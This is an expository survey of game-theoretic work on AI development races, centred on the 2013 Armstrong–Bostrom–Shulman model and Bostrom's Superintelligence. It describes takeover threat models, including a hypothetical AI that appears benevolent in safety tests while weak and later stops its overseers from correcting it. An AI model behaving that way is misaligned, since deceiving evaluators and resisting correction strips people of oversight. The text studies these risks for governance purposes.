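# Races to the bottom on AI safety in strategy and governance work, 2013–2019

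## What race, accident and loss of control mean here

Between 2013 and 2019, a small group of researchers argued that competition gives artificial intelligence (AI) developers a reason to take fewer safety precautions. The first developer to build a very capable system may gain a great deal of wealth or power, and precautions take time and money. Economists had long studied similar patent races, and political scientists had studied arms races. The new element was the technology, which several of these researchers thought might end human control of the future, or human life. Recent papers still use their work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI developers, builds on the first of their race models, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites that model in a discussion of racing and loss of control.

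### Racing and the race to the bottom

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens its study of either-or choices with the case of Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player who suffered a brain injury from a blow with a hockey stick in 1969. Many players went without helmets at the time. One told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them do it. Another, Don Awrey, said after seeing Green that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling remarked that Boston television viewers knew he still didn't.

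Playing without a helmet raises a hockey player's risk of injury, but he sees and hears a little better and may look more intimidating, which improves his team's chances. Once the other team does the same, the advantage cancels out and the extra risk remains. EconPort's teaching page *Why do hockey players support helmet rules* treats this as a game between two teams. Each team's first choice is to play bareheaded against a team in helmets, its second is for both teams to wear helmets, its third is for neither to wear them, and its last is to wear helmets against a bareheaded team. Whatever the opponent does, a team does better by leaving its helmets off, so both teams end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. A rule was needed to change this, and from the 1979–80 season the National Hockey League required all new players to wear helmets. The last player without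 one retired after the 1996–97 season. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) attributes the problem to the fact that hockey rewards relative performance, so a team gains nothing from playing well if its opponents play better.

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead, which give competitors strong reasons to trade away other things they value, including safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define it slightly more narrowly, as a contest in which the company that develops the technology first gains the most. They do not assume that AI development fits this definition. Late entrants to a market sometimes do better than the pioneers, and a race in AI may have no finishing line, only a perpetual effort to stay in front. The pressure in a perpetual race lasts as long as there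 are rivals, whereas the danger in a race with a finishing line is concentrated in the moment when the winner switches on its system.

In a race to the bottom on safety, each developer lowers its precautions because its rivals do, until all of them take more risk than they would like. Precautions come in degrees, so this can happen in small steps. One developer tests a little less and gains some speed; the others now expect to fall behind, and cut their own testing to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this as a ratchet that stops only when the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, possibly a very dangerous one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. It can be bad for everyone in it, as when hockey players all go without helmets.

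It is also an example of a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues deliberately loosen the textbook definition, which requires that a participant do better by not cooperating whatever the others do, as in the helmet game. They require only that each participant thinks it will do better, given what it expects of the others. Under their definition, a change in expectations could change the outcome. A developer that came to trust its rivals to be careful might find that it could be careful too without losing out.

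The hockey comparison is a poor guide in one respect, because the players mostly injure themselves. Dafoe treats the catastrophic risks of AI as negative externalities, which are harms to people other than those responsible for them. A car with bad brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore take too little care even without a rival, so not every shortfall in safety is evidence of a race. Competition that hurts the competitors can also benefit others. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for the firms but mostly good for their customers. A race to the bottom on safety is worse than a price war because it harms both the developers and the public.

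### Shulman's precursor

The hockey players had a league that could impose a rule. Before anyone had modelled an AI race, people disagreed about whether AI developers could have anything similar. Several authors wanted regulation to slow the field down. Others replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) took up this dispute and added an account of how the case of intelligent software differs from that of nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design their own successors, and technology advances too fast for people to deliberate about it or supervise it.

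Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) turned the comparison into an argument about racing. They published it as an extended abstract while Shulman was at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which researched the dangers of advanced AI. A state that started an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals might soon be many technological generations ahead, far enough to disarm a nuclear power safely. The winner would get the benefits of coming first, but a disaster during development would threaten all of humanity. This created a collective action problem wherever speed and safety conflicted.

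They also gave a mechanism. More computing power would let AI systems run much faster than people, or in very many copies. Progress would speed up, and people could no longer supervise the systems in detail. To act at that pace, the systems would need very general ways of making decisions, which are harder to predict and constrain. In the abstract, they announced a game-theoretic model in which the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors, chance in development times, how much speed competitors gain by taking more risk, and how strongly they want to be the first to develop safe AI. The model that the two published with Nick Bostrom in 2013 also includes competitors, risk-taking and rivalry.

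Shulman and Armstrong called the catastrophe "accidental", but they meant harm from a system pursuing its goals rather than a crash or a software fault. Drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, they reasoned that acquiring resources and defending against attack would be useful to systems with a wide variety of goals. Such a system might look benevolent in safety tests while it was weak, then do great harm once it was strong. They considered human extinction among the possible results. Because "accident" can include this kind of catastrophe, readers can tell very little from the word alone about which danger an author fears.

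### An accident, a takeover and a gradual loss of control

Suppose a bank lets an AI system make all its lending decisions. The system misreads a batch of data and approves loans it should refuse. The staff notice, switch it off and repair it. This is an ordinary accident, however much money the bank loses.

Suppose instead that the system has picked up an aim nobody gave it. It lends sensibly while the staff can correct it, but once it has enough money and access, it stops them from correcting it. On the scale of a society, this is a takeover, in which AI systems with unintended aims gain power over people.

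Now suppose that the system does exactly what the bank asks, and better than any loan officer. The rival banks have similar systems. A bank that brings back its loan officers to check the decisions becomes slower and loses customers, so no bank does. After some years, nobody at any of the banks can take the decisions back, even though every system has followed its instructions. If the same thing happens across an economy and its governments, the result is a gradual loss of control, which later writers call gradual disempowerment.

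The term "AI risk" does not distinguish these cases. Asking "accident or loss of control?" does not separate them properly either, because "accident" refers to a cause and "loss of control" to a result. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) define accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. They distinguish these from misuse, in which people use AI for bad ends, and from structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a common definition of loss of control, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition does not specify a cause, so it applies whether or not the system malfunctioned.

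A takeover meets both definitions, because the makers did not intend it and cannot undo it afterwards. It counts as an accident even if the machine planned it long and carefully, since the intentions that count are human ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this point in a footnote about its own use of "unintentional". An expert report on general-purpose AI draws the categories in a similar way. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report places possible loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market.

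So an author who feared a takeover feared both an accident and a loss of control, and there is no point in asking which. It is more useful to ask whether the author also saw the danger in the third bank, where nothing went wrong with any system.

Recent writing labels the distinction differently, and the labels do not match it exactly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates passive from active loss of control. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. In active loss, the systems behave in ways that get around human oversight or oppose it. But active loss can also result from deliberate design, which would make it misuse rather than an accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick,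 overt takeover with an accumulation of threats and vulnerabilities that builds up to a trigger point. That contrast is about speed, and a slow accumulation may include malfunctions. In gradual loss of control in the strict sense, people lose their influence even though no system malfunctions and each does what its user asks.

### Three questions to put to the race literature

We can identify what an author feared by asking three questions: what is the bad outcome, what does racing change, and would harm remain if every AI system worked as intended?

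The first has to look past an author's vocabulary to the events the author describes, as the "accidental" catastrophe of 2011 shows.

Racing may make an accident more likely because developers skip precautions they would otherwise take. It may also favour the wrong winner. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, to be more likely to take the lead. Competition may also be the force that moves decisions from people to machines. To see how much racing matters in a given case, we can imagine the same case without it. A single unhurried developer could still build a system that seizes power, though the developer would have more time to find the fault. The banks would lose most of their reason to keep loan officers out of lending decisions, but not all of it, since people may also hand over decisions simply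 because they trust the machine.

The last question is the most revealing, but the answer depends on what "worked as intended" means. Askell and colleagues call a system safe if it reliably works as intended. This requires more than intent alignment, which means trying to do what the user or operator wants, because a system can try and still fail. The question therefore supposes that the systems have the right aims and are competent. If no harm would then remain, racing is dangerous only because it causes accidents, however large. If some harm would remain, it matters what kind. Misuse would remain, since a weapon in the wrong hands may work perfectly. Harm from the rule of whoever won the race would also remain. Shulman and Armstrong mention permanent totalitarianism as one possible consequence of a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion. Most people would then have lost control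 of their future to other people. In gradual loss of control, that control passes to the AI systems themselves, even though none of them is faulty.

### The works and the people behind them

The 2013 race model came out that October as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford research institute that Bostrom directed. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and later works often cite it under that date. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and his article on the strategic implications of openness in AI development appeared in February 2017.

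In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a paper on the rhetoric and risks of an AI race for strategic advantage. Dafoe wrote a research agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group within FHI that he directed. The first draft dates from July 2017, and he published version 1.0 in August 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay on structural risk appeared in February 2019 on *Lawfare*, a site on law and national security.

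Two further works date from July 2019. Askell and colleagues wrote for OpenAI, an AI developer that could itself take part in a race. Han, Pereira and colleagues, who worked at universities in Middlesbrough, Lisbon and Brussels, wrote *To regulate or not*. They approached the subject through evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population whose members copy the successful ones.

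Most of the other authors were in contact with one another. Dafoe thanks Bostrom, Shulman, Brundage and Zwetsloot. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thank Askell and Brundage, and they thank OpenAI and FHI for institutional support. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who had worked separately.

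## The 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The 2013 report by Armstrong and colleagues is eight pages long and consists mostly of one small game. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, but if the winner has taken too few, everyone suffers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the game for AI but thought it would also fit other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage, and the equations contain nothing specific to software.

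### The rules of the race

The model has n teams. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and is independent of the other teams' capabilities. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The model subtracts safety from capability, so a team that drops every precaution gains as much as a team that becomes one unit more capable. How much this gain matters depends on μ. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ by several units, so reducing safety rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and a small cut in safety can decide the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, describes μ as the average difficulty of developing the technology relative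 to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

Only the winning team's safety level, s, affects what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that hate one another enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

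The model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds an AI, and no team can wait or drop out. The teams choose their safety levels once, simultaneously. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the Nash equilibrium under three different assumptions about what the teams know.

### No team knows any capability

In one case of the model, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it.

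The teams are then all in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway. There, a disaster is now more likely by ε, and since these cases have probability 1/n, the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

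s = μ/(en).

Where this comes to more than 1, the teams choose 1.

For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5. If both chose full safety, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cut its safety to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1, it would win 59.5 per cent of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The rival has the same reason to cut, and neither has reason to stop until both are at 0.5. If one team then moved to 0.4, its expected payoff would be 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238, and if it moved to 0.6, the payoff would be 0.405 × 0.6 = 0.243. Both are slightly less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both chose full safety, but half of all races now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

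With enmity at 0.5, a team no longer gains by being the first to cut safety. If it went from 1 to 0.9, its expected payoff would be 0.595 × 0.9 from its own success plus 0.405 × 0.5 from its rival's, or about 0.74, compared with 0.75 at full safety. Both teams therefore stay at 1, and the risk is zero.

### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can work out its chance of winning, which is (x/μ)^(n−1), the probability that every other team is weaker. Knowing this chance changes how much the team expects to give up by cutting corners, because it bears the extra risk only if it wins. A strong team gives up a lot because it will probably win, while a weak team gives up very little.

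For the derivation, suppose that all teams follow the same rule s(x) and that more capable teams end up with higher scores. A team that lowers its safety by ε overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) above its own, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Its chance of winning goes up by

ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′)μ^(n−1)].

As before, winning instead of losing is worth se. The loss is now ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Setting gain equal to loss and cancelling leaves

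se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

A rule of the form s = kx satisfies this equation if ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k is 1/(en − e + 1) and

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Safety rises in proportion to capability.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, with μ = 1 and e = 0.5. Each team chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1.5, which is 0.6 for the stronger team and about 0.47 for the weaker. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.3 and about 0.23, so the stronger team wins, with a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If neither team had known its own capability, both would have chosen full safety.

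The idea that weaker competitors take more risks has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Unsafe choices were frequent even when the private risk was highest. But unlike the teams in the 2013 model, participants chose repeatedly and could react to each other, so the experiment did not test the model's formula.

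### Every team knows every capability

When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the leading team and the runner-up. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, but its safety is limited by the runner-up's temptation to take more risk and overtake it.

Let the leader choose safety s. To win, the runner-up must make up the gap by being less safe, so its own safety has to be below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The runner-up is indifferent when

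s − Δ = s(1 − e),

which means s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than this, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. If the leader were less safe, it would be running a risk that the competition did not require. So it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e. Teams further down the ranking have a wider gap to close and are even less tempted.

The teams with capabilities 0.9 and 0.7 have a gap of 0.2, so at e = 0.5 the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could win only with a safety level below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the runner-up could have won with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is worth more than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The risk of disaster is now 60 per cent, up from 40 per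 cent when each team knew only its own capability.

The 2013 report contains the leader's choice of safety level but not the runner-up's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the runner-up's choice in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as a limiting case of their model. The runner-up's safety is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.2 in the example, which brings both scores to exactly 0.5. The runner-up narrowly loses, but its low safety prevents the leader from being more careful.

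### Four findings

The risk in a single race depends on the teams' capabilities, so Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all possible capabilities to get the overall probability of disaster. When the teams have no information, this probability is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if they choose full safety.

With private information, the winner's average capability is nμ/(n + 1), and as long as no team reaches full safety the risk is

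1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety averages 0.44, so the risk is 0.56. When μ exceeds en − e + 1, some teams are completely safe and the risk becomes (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)μ^n].

With public information, the average gap is μ/(n + 1), which gives a risk of 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is below e. When μ is above e, some gaps are larger than e but safety cannot exceed 1, so (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n] must be added to the risk. For the same two teams, the risk is 0.333 + 0.083, or about 0.42.

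The authors drew these results as curves for two and five teams. The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
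| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.27 |

The risk varies most with μ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting. When μ is high, the risk is low because a team gains little from taking chances. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change μ, since it depends largely on the technology. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

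Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were more hopeful about reducing enmity. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, and people can lower it by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They wrote that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". However, e, the model's measure of enmity, includes more than hostility. A team that liked its rivals would still have a high e if the winner took everything. In these terms, a windfall clause, which commits AI firms to share extraordinary profits, would lower e by making second place less bad.

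More teams usually mean more danger, and always do when the teams have no information or full information. With private information and a high μ, the effect reverses. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, a team in a field of two needs a capability of 1.5 before it will choose full safety, while in a field of five it needs 3, so any given team is at least as reckless in the larger field. But the winner there is the strongest of five, so a very weak winner is rare. The chance that the best team has a capability below 1.5 is 14 per cent with two teams and less than 1 per cent with five. The risk falls a little, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, and by then the risk is down to about 5 per cent with either number, which makes this a weak argument for more competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommended encouraging groups to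 merge, and thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, provided that the new teams could forget what they knew about each other.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were most surprised by their finding about information. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to allow for the possibility that it is the strongest, in which case its own carelessness would cause the disaster. When teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones see that they have little to lose and cut their precautions, and stronger teams must then give up some safety to stay ahead. All teams would be better off if none of them knew. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the expected payoff for two teams with e = 0.5 is 0.75 times the expected safety, so at μ = 1 a team can expect 0.75 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.44 with public information.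 Yet a team would gain by secretly learning its own capability while its rival stayed ignorant, so the teams face a collective action problem over information as well as over safety.

Learning about rivals has a less consistent effect. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, but their results do not quite support this as a general claim, as they acknowledged in the body of the report. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, public information is safer than private, because a runner-up that knows it is well behind, and does not greatly mind losing, stops competing. At μ = 4, public information is more dangerous. With private information, the winner takes a serious risk only if all the teams are weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/μⁿ. With public information, the two best teams need only be close to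 each other, which can happen at any level of capability, and the probability falls only as 1/μ. For two teams at e = 0.5, public and private information are equally risky when μ is about 1.67.

Information in this model means knowledge of each team's capability, not of its discoveries. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. In the 2013 model, two teams that know they are equal take no precautions, because the capability gap between them is zero. These results conflict less than they seem to, because equal teams in the 2013 model can still win by skipping precautions, whereas a lab that immediately publishes everything it finds cannot get ahead.

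Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They added that secrecy can damage trust and so make agreements harder to reach, which would undo some of its benefit.

### When luck can decide the race

In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues added that their results would point to ways of making AI development safer if the results persisted in more realistic models. Later authors have built several such models.

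In the 2013 game the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered this a strong assumption, because a weaker team sometimes makes a discovery first by luck. They kept the uniformly distributed capabilities, the one-for-one trade-off between safety and performance, and the enmity, but reduced the competitors to two states developing a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). The number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead produces a win. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears, and the safety choices states make when information is public converge on those of the 2013 model.

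Luck mostly makes the race safer, because a state has little reason to give up safety for extra performance that barely changes its odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that in the no-information and private-information cases, risk always rises with decisiveness (how much performance, rather than luck, determines the winner), unless risk is zero. For public information, they proved only that risk is higher when decisiveness is extremely high than when it is close to zero.

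They also confirmed that states are never worse off knowing nothing than knowing only their own capability. Their result on public information differs from the earlier one. They agree that it is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness and enmity are both high, but find that it is safer when decisiveness is lower. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the safer of the two switched at m = 6. This happens because two states that know they are nearly equal each have about an even chance of winning, which is when a little extra performance matters most. As luck plays a larger role, the advantage of extra performance shrinks quickly, and both states raise their safety. States that do not know how close their rival is respond more slowly.

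Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that disclosure helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, while secrecy is safer near the end. They illustrated this with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were more certain of success. The United States then spent huge sums on the project and went ahead with the Trinity test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The project's scientists had calculated that this was improbable, but the worry lasted until after the test.

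Their example of private information is less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When the Americans learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. As the theory predicts, a state that thought it was behind took a dangerous course. But the danger came from the number of weapons, and the episode does not show that American engineers skipped precautions to build them faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman picked their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases cannot test it.

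To follow this advice, a government would also need to know how decisive the race is, and it could not take back information it had shared if the race later became more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that decisiveness may change over time and that a state may misjudge what its rival believes about it, but left both problems for later work.

A further extension removes the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state's own precautions cover only part of the danger, so each has less reason to take them. In this version, risk rises with the loser's share of the danger, whatever the states know. If AI developers test powerful systems before anyone has won, the 2013 figures would understate the risk.

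### When more firms divide the same resources

The 2013 model is poorly suited to studying mergers because each added team brings its own randomly drawn capability, so adding teams changes both the amount of competition and the strength of the best competitor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) separate these effects in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, with a higher risk of doom on arrival.

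This result agrees with the 2013 paper's main finding on the number of teams. It does not reproduce the exception, which relied on the strongest of many teams being very capable, because splitting a fixed pool does not create a stronger leader.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that beyond a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an account of the paper from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work. The other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology, ask for regulation and keep building. The 2013 model cannot represent this situation because every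 race in it ends with an AI and the worst payoff is zero, so its teams never have a reason to prefer that nobody had raced.

In the 2013 game, making every team one unit more capable would change nothing, because only the differences between teams count. In the 2026 model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also raises the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can go into safety as well as speed, and the risk may fall. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. The 2026 paper favours combining measures that reduce the number of competitors with support for those that remain, and it finds merit in a cautious government project.

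They are also fairly optimistic about what one firm can do alone. If it credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, leaving all of them better off. The teams in the 2013 model choose simultaneously and cannot make such a commitment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is more pessimistic, since rivals in its model slow down only partly and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. This disagreement matters for any developer considering a voluntary pledge, but the models alone cannot settle it because the answer depends on how the prize is divided.

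Both the 2013 and the 2026 model leave out reactions during the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated only the point at which their ratchet stops. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class both models as static games in which firms decide only once. In their own dynamic model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Leaving out reactions may be the most serious simplification for AI, because a developer that saw its systems becoming dangerous could add precautions halfway through, and a rival that saw this could follow or press ahead.

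### A disaster without a description

In their introduction, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman cite arguments that the first true AIs are likely to be extremely powerful and could be dangerous if people do not control them carefully. One of the works they cite is the Omohundro paper on resource-seeking that Shulman and Armstrong had used in 2011. They also mention research on "friendly AI", which aims to design precautions that would give an AI values compatible with human ones. These references suggest that they feared an AI takeover, but they write that they "won't go that far", and in their model they assume only that there is some probability of an AI-related disaster, which rises as the developers skimp on precautions.

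The disaster in the equations can thus be any accident that is equally bad for every team. It could be an AI takeover, a failure in which the AI has no aims at all, or a laboratory leak that starts a pandemic. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their version of the model to biological weapons. A reader who cites the model as evidence that racing leads to a loss of control is adding a premise about what the disaster would be. That premise comes from the works cited in the introduction, and the mathematics neither supports nor contradicts it.

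In this model, racing changes only how much precaution teams take, not which team wins. With no information, all teams choose the same level of safety, so the most capable one finishes first. With private or public information, the most capable team is less safe than it would like to be but still finishes first. In the 2011 abstract, by contrast, cavalier powers were more likely to take the lead. The 2013 model has no especially reckless teams because all teams have the same enmity and the same beliefs about the danger. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a weak and careless state sometimes beats a stronger one through luck, so part of the 2011 concern returns.

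If every team has a safety level of 1, every system works as intended and the probability of disaster is zero, however many teams there are and however fast they go. A team that loses the race is still worse off than if it had won, by the enmity e, and at e = 1 a rival's perfectly safe AI is as bad for that team as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a motive for taking risks, which people should try to reduce, and do not count the loser's disappointment as part of the danger, though enmity could also be read as a fear of living under the winner's rule.

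The model also leaves out harm from competition between safe systems, since it never contains two systems at once. The game ends when the first AI either works or causes a disaster. Modelling the banks that cannot afford to bring back their loan officers would require a game that continues after that, with many working systems in use and rivals that still have to keep up with one another. Bostrom retold the 2013 model in *Superintelligence* a year later and also wrote there about futures of that kind.

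## Bostrom on competition, 2014 and 2017

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not describe the disaster in their model, but Bostrom (2014) did so a year later in *Superintelligence*. The book is about machines that far surpass people in general intelligence, and about the difficulty of controlling what such a machine would do, which he called the control problem. He thought people would probably get only one chance to solve it, because a superintelligence with unfriendly aims would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences. A team that cuts its precautions therefore risks a technical failure that leads to a takeover, in which everyone loses control of the future.

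### What the winner gets

A race is more dangerous when second place is worth little, and Bostrom thought it might be worth nothing. The first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". It could then form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or a single AI.

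Whether anyone gets so far ahead depends on the takeoff, the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before a second one starts its own. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it at the same time. To estimate typical leads, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The second country trailed by about one month in human spaceflight, four months in satellites and intercontinental missiles, and three to five years in the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and missiles with multiple warheads.

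Even a takeoff lasting a year could produce a single winner. In Bostrom's example, two projects start six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world combined. Strong superintelligence takes three more months. The leader reaches it in month 12, three months before the follower reaches its crossover point. By month 15, the leader could have permanently disabled the other project.

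A state in that position might hold back. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to rule the world. Bostrom suggested several reasons for such restraint: governments dislike large gambles, conspirators fear one another, and conquest is costly. He thought few of them would apply to a superintelligent AI.

### What a close rival does to work on control

In Bostrom's account, a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the rival is not real. The Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close behind.

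Work on the control problem takes people and time that could go into making the system more capable, and a project with a rival close behind has less of both to spare. One of Bostrom's examples shows how much a lead could help. Suppose a project can run whole brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains, six months before anyone else and at 100,000 times the speed of the originals. If the emulations were patient and cared about safety, they could work on the control problem for 50,000 years of their own time before facing competition.

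He also summarizes the 2013 model, but draws firmer conclusions than it supports. He writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario, and that the race always gets worse when the teams know more. The 2013 results include exceptions to both claims.

A state that was losing the race might also attack the leader's project, and the leader, expecting this, might strike first. But Bostrom thought most of the expected harm would come from "the downgrade of precaution". Competition between companies or university teams could therefore be almost as bad as competition between states. Mistrust would add to the harm, since hostile teams are less likely to share ideas about how to control AI.

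He did not think that removing the race would remove the danger, because the control problem looked hard to him in any case.

### Why he favoured collaboration

Bostrom expected that developers who worked together would have less reason to hurry and could put more resources into safety. He also expected a broad collaboration to share the gains more widely, which he thought fair because everyone bears the risk.

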